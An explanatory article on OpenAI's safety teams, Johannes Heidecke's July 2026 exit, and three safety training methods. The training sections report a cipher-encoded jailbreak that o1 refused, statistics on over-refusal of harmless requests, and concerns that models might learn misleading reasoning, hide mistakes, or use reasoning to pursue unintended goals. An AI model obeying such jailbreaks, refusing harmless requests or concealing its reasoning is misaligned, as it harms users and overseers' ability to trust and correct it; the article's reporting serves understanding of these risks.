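# Johannes Heidecke's departure from OpenAI and the July 2026 merger of its safety and research teams

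## How OpenAI organised its safety work before July 2026

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems since 2024, told staff that he was leaving the company. His exit followed a reorganisation that put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, a research executive who became vice president of research and safety (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, WIRED).

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its aim was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at most intellectual work, and to do so for the benefit of humanity. Safety was part of that aim from the start, but OpenAI has repeatedly changed who is in charge of it. Between May 2024 and February 2026, the company closed three safety teams, and a fourth changed leaders several times.

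### What "safety" covers at an AI company

Safety work covers several jobs that have little in common day to day. After its first round of training, a language model will continue almost any text, helpful or harmful, so developers train it further, with examples and feedback, to answer ordinary requests and refuse dangerous ones. This is alignment in the practical sense of making a model's behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Another job is writing down what the developers intend, which OpenAI does in a document called the model spec.

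Testing models for dangerous abilities is a separate kind of safety work. Testers examine what a model could do if someone misused it or if its training failed, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen or breaking into a company's network unaided. They run standard tests (evaluations) and also act as attackers themselves (red teaming), often in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that gives the model no access to outside systems. This work matters most for frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability at the time. When OpenAI releases such a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report that describes the safety tests and the model's known problems.

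Policing misuse mostly starts after release. Staff build filters, look into suspicious accounts and cut off people who use the product for fraud or propaganda. Social media companies did this work, which they called trust and safety, long before chatbots existed.

Other research is not tied to a product. Some of it concerns systems that do not exist yet, especially models more capable than the humans supervising them. Much of today's training relies on human judges who can tell a good answer from a bad one, and it is an open question how well such methods will work when the judges can no longer do so.

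Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor on OpenAI's board, described how the company divided its safety work when he testified in spring 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against it. According to The Verge's article *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, he named a safety systems team for guardrails and evaluations, a preparedness team, an alignment team, a model policy team that develops the model spec, and other teams that carry out investigations.

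Kolter's figure of 200 includes all of these jobs. Counts of people who work only on the dangers of AGI are far smaller. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company once had about 30 such people and that about 16 were left by August 2024. This is one former employee's estimate, and it does not conflict with Kolter's figure because it covers a narrower group.

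A safety team's reporting line, the chain of managers it answers to, also matters. Safety staff can work under the same managers as the people who build the models (integration), or have their own reporting line and the authority to object to a release or stop it (independence).

### Three teams in place of one, 2023

In early 2023, Dave Willner led OpenAI's trust and safety team. Its mandate was to keep OpenAI's models and products from producing disinformation, hate speech and other harmful content, according to *OpenAI Overhauls Content Moderation Efforts as Elections Loom* (Woo and Palazzolo, 2024) in The Information. Willner left in July 2023, and The Verge reported that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, would run the team while the company looked for a "technically-skilled lead".

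OpenAI seems never to have hired one. In November 2023 the board removed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and soon reinstated him. In the weeks that followed, according to Woo and Palazzolo, the company appeared to drop the search. It replaced its trust and safety division with three groups, which The Verge listed in *OpenAI split its trust and safety team*. Safety Systems would work on deploying advanced models safely, Superalignment would work on AI that surpasses human intelligence, and Preparedness would assess the safety of the underlying models.

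"Split" describes this only loosely. OpenAI had announced Superalignment in July 2023, the month Willner left, and Preparedness in October, and neither had much to do with hate speech. Only Safety Systems took on anything like the old team's work, and even its emphasis was different. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives protecting users' privacy and preventing language models from making false statements as examples of the team's tasks. Those tasks concern a model's output more than its users' behaviour. Lilian Weng led the team, and Heidecke later took over from her.

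### Superalignment, July 2023 to May 2024

Superalignment had the most ambitious goal of any safety team at OpenAI. It aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system smarter than all humans combined, within four years, by mid-2027. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, described this goal in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview on the research podcast AXRP.

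The company promised the team a fifth of the compute, or processing power, it had already secured. Many later accounts described the pledge more broadly. Leike spoke of 20% of the compute "secured so far", and OpenAI's paper for the UK government's AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023 gave the cutoff as June 2023. On that wording, the pledge was a fixed amount that would shrink as a share of OpenAI's total compute as the company bought more chips. CIO Dive noted that OpenAI launched a $10 million grant programme alongside the effort.

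The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever left in mid-May 2024, and Leike announced his resignation two days later, after a long disagreement with the company's leaders over priorities. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Fortune also reported that the team had never received the computing power OpenAI had promised. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves High-Profile Safety Team After Chief Scientist Sutskever’s Exit* (2024) described the change a little more mildly, reporting that the group would no longer exist as a standalone entity.

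Part of the work passed to John Schulman, another cofounder. A spokesperson told CIO Dive that he had taken an expanded role as head of alignment science. He held it for about three months before leaving in August for Anthropic, a rival laboratory that former OpenAI staff had founded. Kolter testified in 2026 that other teams were doing "some" of the research that had belonged to Superalignment, which leaves the amount unclear.

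On 28 May, eleven days after Bloomberg's report, OpenAI (2024) announced that its board had created a Safety and Security Committee above the teams. The committee would make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions, starting with a 90-day review of the company's processes. Four directors, including Altman, led it. Five staff members also sat on it: Weng, Schulman, Aleksander Madry (head of preparedness), Matt Knight (head of security) and Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. In September 2024 Kolter joined as chair and Altman left the committee. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that the committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only existential dangers.

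Of the five people on the staff list, only Knight and Pachocki still held the same or similar jobs by April 2025, according to Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry. The other three were the ones who had run safety teams.

### Preparedness, from October 2023

OpenAI announced the Preparedness team in October 2023, with Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as its head. The team was to join up three activities (assessing what frontier models can do, running evaluations and internal red teaming) and use them to "track, evaluate, forecast and protect against" catastrophic risks. OpenAI named four areas:

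- persuasion tailored to individuals
- cybersecurity
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning a model that copies itself and keeps itself running without human help

The team also had to write the company's policy on such risks. OpenAI published it in December 2023 as the Preparedness Framework, which sets danger thresholds for model capabilities and the safeguards each requires.

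Obsolete dates the Preparedness team to December 2023, probably because it confuses the team with the framework. Mądry was already speaking as the team's head at a Senate forum on 6 December (Mądry, 2023, *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*). Three days later, in the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (2023), he still introduced it as "a new team I'm building".

He had the job for about nine months. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning. The move became public through press reports. CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* noted that it came less than a week before a group of Democratic senators wrote to Altman with questions about safety. The timing attracted comment but is not evidence of the motive. OpenAI told CNBC that Madry would continue core safety work in the new role.

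Accounts of who replaced him differ. Kaur and Biswas (2024) reported for Reuters that Altman wrote that two executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Weng, were taking over "as part of unifying our safety work". They also cited The Information's report that a researcher, Tejal Patwardhan, would manage much of the work. Obsolete names Candela as the new head, while Business Insider's *Lilian Weng, vice president of research and safety at OpenAI* (2024) says Weng took over the team. These accounts would be broadly consistent if Weng oversaw the team, Candela headed it and Patwardhan ran it day to day, but this arrangement is inferred from them.

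Candela had stepped down by April 2025, when he announced that he had become an "intern" on a healthcare team. A company spokesperson then told Obsolete that preparedness work was now spread over multiple teams, covering capabilities, evaluations, safety mitigations and other areas, and that OpenAI had consolidated "all governance" under the Safety Advisory Group. This internal body reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and advises leadership on its release. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, had by then chaired the group for two months, under a system of rotating one-year terms.

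It is unclear whether Preparedness was still a team in 2025 or had become a label for work that several teams shared. It had a head again in February 2026, when Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic, as TechCrunch reported in *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). Kolter referred to a preparedness team that spring. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but the company replied that the team still existed. Constantin (2026) described the dispute for The Next Web in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

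### Lilian Weng's title in 2024

Glaese's current job title seems to have come from Altman's "unifying" of safety work in July 2024.

Weng joined OpenAI in 2018. OpenAI's announcement of the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024 listed her as Head of Safety Systems. On 24 October, Business Insider called her vice president of research and safety, and described her takeover of Preparedness as part of a broader effort to consolidate safety research under her. She resigned in November, and her last day was 15 November. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, published the week after she resigned, also called her vice president of research and safety. VOI's *Lilian Weng's Main Security Researcher Resigns From OpenAI*, an Indonesian report on her farewell post, used the same title and described her as the former head of the Safety Systems team.

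So the title was not new in July 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) called it "a newly created role", but judging by the 2024 coverage, that is wrong, at least about the name. Zeff, who had seen the internal memo, wrote only that Glaese would take on "an expanded role". The three outlets from 2024 may well have shared a source, such as Weng's own profile, but that source cannot have been her farewell post, because Business Insider was using the title before she announced her exit.

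The reports are much less clear about what authority came with the title. Business Insider describes safety research coming together under Weng, but does not describe her running research on new models. A vice president of "research and safety" could have authority over both or could be a safety manager within the research organisation. It is therefore unclear whether Glaese's job is a revival of the old one or a bigger job with the same title.

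It is also unclear when Heidecke took over Safety Systems. Zeff reports that he did so in 2024, after Weng left to cofound Thinking Machines Lab, an AI startup. But if Weng had already handed over the team when she became vice president, as VOI's "former" suggests, Heidecke may have started under a boss with the same title that Glaese received when Heidecke was leaving. He held the post by April 2025, when the Singapore Conference on AI's *Johannes HEIDECKE* (2025) page listed him as Head of Safety Systems.

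### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Two smaller teams did less technical work on future AI than Superalignment. AGI Readiness, under Miles Brundage, advised the company on how prepared it and the rest of the world were to handle increasingly powerful AI. Brundage resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI, partly over limits on what he could publish, and OpenAI broke up the team.

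Part of the work of Brundage's team went to Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist, Fortune (2024) reported, citing Brundage's announcement. Brundage did not specify there where the other staff would go. Obsolete wrote that other departments absorbed the team. Richard Ngo, a governance researcher who had worked under Brundage, resigned within weeks.

A month before Brundage left, Altman announced another team, Mission Alignment, led by the safety researcher Joshua Achiam. Its job was to help employees and the public understand OpenAI's mission and the effects of AI, not to align models, despite its name. The team started four months after Superalignment closed, but it had nothing resembling the earlier team's technical goal of controlling a superintelligent system by 2027. The Next Web's description of it as "Superalignment's successor" is therefore hard to accept except in terms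 of timing.

Mission Alignment had only seven people when OpenAI closed it in February 2026, 16 months after creating it. Achiam became "chief futurist", and the company moved the others to different teams.

After that, no group on Kolter's list had the stated job of studying future, smarter-than-human systems. The research may have continued in the alignment team or elsewhere, and Kolter testified that some of it did. But it no longer had its own team or a leader who could speak solely for that work.

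### Who led what in June 2026

The main posts just before the reorganisation were roughly as follows. The names are fairly certain, but most of the reporting lines are uncertain because OpenAI does not publish a full organisation chart.

| Post | Holder in June 2026 | Answered to |
|---|---|---|
| Head of safety systems | Johannes Heidecke | Unknown; apparently not Glaese |
| Vice president of research and head of alignment | Mia Glaese | Unknown; probably Mark Chen, chief research officer |
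| Head of preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | Unknown |
| Chief futurist | Joshua Achiam | Unknown |
| Chair of the Safety Advisory Group | Unknown; Sandhini Agarwal from about February 2025, for a one-year term | The group advises OpenAI's leadership |
| Chair of the Safety and Security Committee | Zico Kolter | The full board |

The entry for Heidecke is based on the wording of the July memo. According to Zeff, Chen wrote in it that the safety teams would *now* report to Glaese, which implies that they had reported to someone else before. The guess about Glaese is based on her research title and Chen's announcement of her promotion.

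Agarwal's position is also uncertain, because her term ended in early 2026 if OpenAI kept to one-year terms, and no successor has been publicly named. She was still at the company in June. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that she left in July and had previously led safety teams. Saachi Jain, who became interim head of safety systems after Heidecke, had also led safety teams before the change, though Zeff does not name the teams. OpenAI also had a head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, but it is unclear how her role related to the safety teams.

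The division between Safety Systems and Preparedness is also unclear. Kolter listed them as separate teams, but The Next Web counts the company's preparedness evaluations as part of Heidecke's work. Safety Systems may have run the tests while Preparedness managed the framework, or Scandinaro's team may have been part of Heidecke's organisation.

Alignment work also overlapped between the research and safety teams. Glaese was both head of alignment and a vice president of research, so some of the people who trained OpenAI's models to behave well were on the research side before July 2026. Others worked for Heidecke, whose responsibilities included model alignment and a method of training models using written rules, according to The Next Web.

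## The July 2026 reorganisation and Heidecke's exit

WIRED broke the news on the evening of Friday 10 July 2026. Zeff reported that Heidecke had told staff that week he was leaving, and described a staff memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer, about a new structure for the safety teams. Chen also gave WIRED a statement thanking Heidecke for his work, so OpenAI confirmed the departure from the start. The memo has not been published in full, and outsiders know its contents only from Zeff, who saw it.

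Saturday's coverage mostly repeated his report. Wong summarised it for Bloomberg in *OpenAI safety head Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle, says Wired*, and Jackson Chen (2026) covered it for Engadget in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. On Monday 13 July, Business Insider added comments from Mark Chen and a company spokesperson. A Chinese summary, 金融界's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026), translates those comments, so it conveys OpenAI's reasoning but not its exact words.

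Reports differ on whether Heidecke's exit came before, during or after the reorganisation. Zeff wrote that the exit "follows" the reorganisation, while Engadget's headline made it part of the reorganisation. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* gives both orders, placing the reorganisation after the exit in the line under the headline and before it in the first paragraph. According to 金融界's summary of OpenAI's account, Heidecke decided to leave while the company was bringing safety work closer to research.

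Nobody has published the date of the memo. Zeff's account includes the choice of Saachi Jain as interim head of safety systems. If that detail came from the memo, as seems likely, Chen already knew when he wrote it that Heidecke was leaving. Heidecke probably decided to leave after planning for the new structure had begun, and Chen then announced the structure and Jain's interim role together. This sequence is an inference, but it fits most of the accounts.

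### Chen's explanation to staff and to the press

In the two sentences of the memo that Zeff quotes, Chen told staff that demands on safety were still increasing because OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence", which had also made release cycles much shorter. As a result, he wrote, the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

Speed could cause such trouble because several groups at OpenAI share the work of preparing a new model for release. If releases are too close together for the groups to work one after another, some staff are still testing one model while others train the next, and a fault found late in testing leaves little time to retrain. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 in the same week as Heidecke's announcement.

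In his statement to WIRED, which did not mention speed, Chen said that safety work should be integrated with the development of frontier models and have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The Next Web places this line in Chen's memo to employees, but Zeff, who had both texts, attributes it to the public statement. The attribution matters because, in the published quotations, only the public statement promised safety staff more influence. The quoted part of the memo describes a coordination problem, and Zeff reports nothing from it about whether safety staff would have more or less say over a release.

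By Monday a spokesperson had given Business Insider a more general argument. In 金融界's rendering, it was that people can make the right safety decisions only if they understand a model's basic capabilities, and the right research decisions only if they understand the possible effects on safety. For example, a tester who does not know that a training run has made a model much better at hacking may choose tests that are too easy. A researcher who does not know that a training method teaches models to hide mistakes may keep using it. Sharing this knowledge does not obviously require a shared boss, an objection that is part of the wider argument over integration.

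OpenAI also described safety as reducing AI's negative effects while releasing its benefits, and therefore called it central to its mission. This definition is so broad that it is hard to name any work at the company that falls outside it.

### The new reporting line

Jain has replaced Heidecke as head of safety systems on an interim basis and, under the new structure, reports directly to Glaese. Some early coverage blurred the distinction between Jain's role and Glaese's. Engadget, for instance, wrote in its summary line that an executive in charge of both research and safety was taking over Heidecke's role.

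Glaese probably still reports to Chen. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a Substack commentary by aidatumpoint, states this as fact but gives no source. Zeff does not say who she reports to.

In August, while disputing the report that it had disbanded the Preparedness team, OpenAI described the level below Jain. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement (a model's ability to help build better models), "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Jain in turn reports to Glaese, who probably reports to Chen. Whether the same research leaders had worked under Heidecke is unclear.

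The spokesperson left out the word "interim". In July, The Next Web wrote that Jain would fill in while OpenAI looked for a permanent head. Zeff's report does not mention that search. OpenAI may have given Jain the job permanently by mid-August, or the spokesperson may have shortened the title.

How much the reorganisation changed depends on whom Heidecke reported to before it, which OpenAI has not made public. If he reported to Chen, the safety teams were already part of the research organisation, and the new structure added a layer of management between them and its head. If he reported to someone outside research, such as Altman, the safety teams lost a reporting line to the company's leadership that did not run through research. The Next Web's phrase "folded safety into research" suggests the second case, but the article does not name Heidecke's former manager.

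The same article says this is the second time in less than two years that OpenAI has put its safety organisation under a research lead, but it does not identify the first. The closures it lists (Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment) affected separate teams and did not move the whole safety organisation. The closest match is the 2024 consolidation under Lilian Weng, but it is unclear how much research she ran, so the article's count is doubtful.

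"Merger" could also mislead, because Safety Systems kept its name and its own head, and OpenAI combined the management above it. Chen remained chief research officer, and none of these accounts describes the teams that train OpenAI's main models moving under Glaese. Her title covers research and safety, but how much of the research she controls is not public. OpenAI told Business Insider that she would bring safety work deeper into the research teams, which implies changes to daily work as well as to the organisation chart.

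### Heidecke, Glaese and Jain

Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst and later led Safety Systems for about two years. According to 金融界, his group assessed the risks of models before release and took steps to reduce them. Headlines calling him OpenAI's "head of safety" overstated the scope of his role, because alignment and Preparedness had their own heads.

Glaese's previous post was in alignment, and Jain's was leading safety teams. Zeff calls Glaese's new job an expansion of her role, so she presumably kept responsibility for alignment. Reporters wrote little else about their careers and gave no starting dates or earlier employers for either of them.

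OpenAI moved safety under a research manager, but one from within the field. Glaese's speciality was alignment, which is itself safety work, although "research executive" could suggest someone whose job was to make models more capable. Jain was an internal choice who already knew the teams.

### What is not known about Heidecke's exit

No published evidence shows whether Heidecke resigned because of the reorganisation. OpenAI said that he decided to leave, which, if accurate, means that the company did not dismiss him. Its wording is consistent with several reasons for leaving. He could have left because the new structure would have put a manager above him, because he had had enough after five years, or because he had another offer. It is also unclear whether the company asked him to stay on under Glaese.

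Heidecke's own account of his exit is missing. According to 金融界, he had made no public statement between Friday's news and Business Insider's article on Monday. Axios's 14 August review of OpenAI's departures included no comment from him. His silence is weak evidence about why he left, since people leave companies quietly for many reasons.

His last day is uncertain as well. Zeff gives no date, and aidatumpoint puts it at the end of July, again without attribution. Axios counted him among those who had already left by mid-August, which fits a July exit but does not confirm one. None of these reports names a new employer.

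### Other leadership changes that week

Other senior people also announced exits. Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, had told colleagues a few days earlier he would leave. Fidji Simo, whom Zeff calls the "CEO of AGI deployment" and Axios describes as the company's number two under Altman, told staff she would step down after a long medical leave. She stayed on as an adviser.

Greg Brockman, an OpenAI cofounder, had been running the product teams in Simo's absence. The company said he would keep running them and would also take on go-to-market strategy, meaning how OpenAI sells its products. Brockman told reporters at a roundtable in July that he had focused on computing power and "model execution" the previous year and was now focused on the "compute-powered economy".

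Within a few days, OpenAI put one executive in charge of both its products and its sales strategy, and gave another a post covering both research and safety. Nobody has reported that the two changes were parts of one plan. Simo's departure had a medical explanation, and Brockman had already been covering much of her job.

Business executives continued to leave in August, when Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, and Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, departed. Axios attributed the recent changes more to strategy than to the general movement of staff between AI companies, and linked them to OpenAI's expected stock market listing. One of its unnamed sources called the departures a long-overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders. That remark shouldn't be applied to Heidecke, because it appears in a passage about the business executives and Axios covers the safety exits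 separately. Chen's thanks are the only comment on Heidecke's work from a named OpenAI executive.

More than a month before Dresser's final week, the head of safety had told staff he was leaving. Axios also mentions his exit in a sentence about departures that week, which could suggest that he resigned in August.

### Early reactions

Many of the first reactions were about turnover. Gizmodo compared leading safety at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers. Andrew Curran, an AI commentator cited by 金融界, called the run of departures a curse, in a reference to *Harry Potter*.

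Turnover was high among OpenAI's safety leaders as a group, but lower in the post of head of safety systems than the jokes imply. The jokes group together people who held different jobs. Gizmodo's timeline includes Jan Leike, Miles Brundage, Achiam and Andrea Vallone (who led safety research related to mental health), but none of them is known to have been head of safety systems. The only known holders of that post between the team's creation in late 2023 and July 2026 were Weng and Heidecke.

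Gizmodo was more careful about motive and offered two readings. The generous one was that AI is an immature industry, and the points at which a company needs safety checks may change as it learns how to build its products, so a test that is sensible today could cause needless delay later. The harsher one was that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to release products faster, and afterwards cited coordination as the reason. Gizmodo wrote that there was "no actual direct evidence" for the harsher reading.

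That was a fair description of the public record in the days after WIRED's report, but the record consisted of only two sentences of a memo and one statement to the press, with nothing from Heidecke. Chen's reference to shorter release cycles does not settle the matter, because a company could respond to faster releases by involving safety staff earlier or by giving them less time, and could describe either as better coordination.

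The Next Web said the reorganisation followed a familiar pattern, and reported both Chen's case for it and unnamed critics' worry that safety staff would have less power to delay a product. It took Glaese's title as a sign that OpenAI wanted safety to remain a named priority, and also pointed to a Safety Fellowship for outside researchers that the company had launched on 6 April. The fellowship is weak support for that view, since it began three months before the change and has no evident effect on who inside OpenAI can object to a launch. aidatumpoint was more critical and argued that the number of departures mattered much less than the structure.

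## Training models to follow safety rules: the research done under Heidecke

OpenAI researchers published three training methods between 2024 and August 2025: rule-based rewards, deliberative alignment and safe completions. Rule-based rewards is the written-rules method in Heidecke's remit.

All three deal with the same trade-off. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests more often tends to make it refuse harmless ones too, which researchers call over-refusal. For example, a chatbot should refuse to explain how to build a bomb, but it should help a programmer who asks how to "kill" a process, that is, stop a running program.

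Each method changes a standard training sequence. Developers start with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies, each reply gets a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score usually comes from a reward model, a second model trained on human rankings to predict which replies people prefer.

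### Rule-based rewards

Human rankings go wrong when annotators have vague instructions. Mu, Helyar and colleagues reported in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) that some annotators, when ranking replies to requests about self-harm, preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users elsewhere. Fixing such errors often means paying for new labels, and any change in policy can make old labels wrong.

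Their method replaces most of this labelling with written rules and a language model that checks whether replies follow them. The method starts with a policy that sorts requests by the kind of reply they should get. A request for criminal advice should get a hard refusal, meaning a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. A request to summarise a news article about a crime should get a full answer.

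The researchers then split each rule into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a reply, such as "the reply contains a short apology" or "the reply criticises the user's morals". They did this because language models answer one narrow question more accurately than they rate a whole reply against a long policy.

A separate model, the grader, receives the request, the reply and a proposition, and outputs yes or no. The score for the proposition is the probability of a "yes". On replies the researchers had labelled by hand, the largest grader was right 93.6% of the time and the smallest 43.8%.

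Combinations of propositions also define five classes of reply, from "ideal" down to "disallowed". To find the probability that a reply belongs to a class, the researchers multiplied the relevant proposition scores and rescaled the results across the classes. The total reward for a reply *c* to a prompt *p* is

R(p, c) = M(p, c) + w₁φ₁(p, c) + w₂φ₂(p, c) + … + wₙφₙ(p, c)

Here M is the ordinary reward, from a reward model trained only on helpfulness rankings. Each φ is the probability for a proposition or a class, and each w is its weight.

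Suppose a user asks for malware, which calls for a hard refusal. In one experiment, Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand: 1 for an ideal reply, 1/3 for an acceptable reply with stylistic flaws, −1/3 for an unacceptable or illogical reply, and −1 for disallowed content. The table applies these weights to three replies, using probabilities and ordinary rewards invented for illustration.

| Reply | Class probabilities | Rule-based reward | Ordinary reward | Total |
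|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, polite refusal | 0.85 ideal, 0.15 flawed style | 0.85 + 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.10 ideal, 0.90 flawed style | 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Working malware | 1.00 disallowed | −1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

The malware has by far the highest ordinary reward because the user asked for it. Adding the rules moves it to last place. But if its ordinary reward had been 2.50, its total would have been 1.50, again the highest, so the rules' weights have to be large enough for the model being trained.

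For their main results the researchers therefore fitted the weights automatically. The fitting program takes pairs of replies to the same prompt and adds a penalty whenever the better reply does not lead by at least 1:

penalty = max(0, 1 + R(worse reply) − R(better reply))

In the example, the polite refusal scores only 0.40 higher than the lecture, so the penalty is 0.60 and the program would change the weights to widen the gap. The pairs came from about 6,700 prompts, each with four replies that a model wrote to specification. The fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are only about twenty weights for each type of reply. The researchers labelled just 518 replies by hand to tune the grader's instructions.

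The team compared the resulting model with one trained on safety rankings from experienced annotators and one trained without safety data. Team members judged the replies without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety feedback | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
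| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it weights unsafe replies and needless refusals equally. The model trained with rule-based rewards scored higher than the human-feedback model, 97.1 against 91.7, only because it refused fewer harmless requests. The human-feedback model was safer, including on unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where 99.8% of its replies were safe against 96.0% for rule-based rewards. Even the model without safety data had a higher F1 than the human-feedback model, so a higher F1 does not by itself show that a model is safer.

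After its first training run, the human-feedback model refused every harmless request in the test set, because the annotators had supplied too few examples in which refusing a harmless prompt was the bad answer. The researchers added such examples by hand and retrained the model before the comparison. Rule-based rewards avoid this problem because the grader penalises a needless refusal as soon as the model produces one.

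Mu and colleagues acknowledged that explicit rules are hard to write for subjective qualities, such as what makes a good essay, and that moving the feedback from people to a language model could magnify that model's biases.

### Deliberative alignment

Under rule-based rewards, the grader uses the rules, but the model in training gets only example replies and scores, and has to infer the policy from those. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), by Melody Guan and colleagues, names this kind of indirect learning as one cause of safety failures. Another was that models had to answer difficult requests without time to think.

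The researchers designed their solution for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI used it on o1 and o3, its first models of this type. The researchers started with a model that had been trained to be helpful, without any safety data, and then trained it in two stages.

The supervised stage teaches the model the rules. The researchers give it a prompt together with the relevant part of OpenAI's safety specification, a written account of what the model may and may not do. The model reasons about the specification and answers. A judge model that also has the specification filters out poor examples. The researchers then delete the specification from the prompt and train the model on the user's request, the reasoning and the answer. Since the rules now appear only in the reasoning, the model has to learn to recall them.

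In the reinforcement stage, the model answers more prompts, and the judge scores the answers against the specification. According to BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, the judge receives the prompt and the answer but not the reasoning. If the judge also scored the reasoning, training could teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, and the reasoning would then be poor evidence of why the model acted as it did.

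Neither stage needs human-written answers. Cost is one reason to avoid them, and the paper's introduction, reproduced in the Chinese blog post *LLMs之o3*, gives another: as models improve, fewer people are qualified to label their output.

OpenAI illustrated the result with a jailbreak, an attempt to get round a model's safety training. A user asked for untraceable payment methods for a pornography site so that the police could not find him. He wrote the request in a simple letter-substitution code and told the model not to print the decoded text. o1 decoded the message in its reasoning, identified the trick, reviewed the policy on helping with crime, and refused.

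The announcement described improvements on both harmful and harmless requests but gave few figures. OpenAI (2025) published figures two months later in the system card for another model, GPT-4.5. Against the strongest tenth of jailbreak techniques in the StrongREJECT test, o1 scored 0.87, while GPT-4o, an earlier model that does not reason before answering, scored 0.37. On a set of difficult harmful requests, o1 avoided unsafe output 92% of the time, compared with 83% for GPT-4o. The gain on harmless requests was smaller. On XSTest, a set of innocent questions that sound dangerous, o1 answered 92% and GPT-4o answered 89%.

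These figures cannot show how much of the improvement came from deliberative alignment, because o1 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. The two models tied at 0.97 on jailbreaks that human testers devised. The attacks in the tests were also mostly designed for models that do not reason, as the blogger thezvi pointed out in *On Deliberative Alignment*.

He thought the method worked well for teaching a model stated rules, but wrote that it would frighten him as a company's main alignment strategy because it assumes the model is already trying to do the right thing. A model with bad goals could use the extra reasoning to pursue them more effectively. Mistakes in the initial set-up could also become entrenched, since a model judges the answers during training and humans check only afterwards.

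Guan and colleagues did not claim to have solved that problem. They acknowledged in their discussion section that more advanced models might develop goals their developers did not intend, and that progress in alignment might not keep up with capabilities. A later outside study, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), attributes unsafe behaviour in models trained with deliberative alignment to the base model they started from.

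### Safe completions

Deliberative alignment gave models a better way to decide whether to refuse, but o3 still either helped or refused. That works poorly for dual-use requests, which can serve legitimate or harmful ends. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3 two differently worded requests for the same technical information about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. It answered the neutrally worded request in full, with figures, and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

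Their alternative was to judge the answer instead of guessing the user's intent. It keeps the supervised stage of deliberative alignment but teaches three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement stage, one model scores the reply's safety (*s*) and another its helpfulness (*h*), each from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

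r = h × s

To illustrate with invented scores, full instructions in response to a dual-use question might get 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which gives a reward of 0.9 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. General advice that leaves out the dangerous details might get 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it.

Multiplying the scores fixes a problem with the additive formula of rule-based rewards, in which a reply's helpfulness could outweigh its penalty. A reply with a safety score of 0 now gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is. But a mildly unsafe reply with 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety gets 0.72, more than the fully safe advice, so the results depend heavily on how strictly the safety model scores borderline cases.

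OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. The old version required the model to refuse anything that looked like a request for advice on wrongdoing. The new one requires it to consider whether its reply would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model can answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods, but it should refuse a user who announces an intention to blow up a building, even if the information is harmless in itself.

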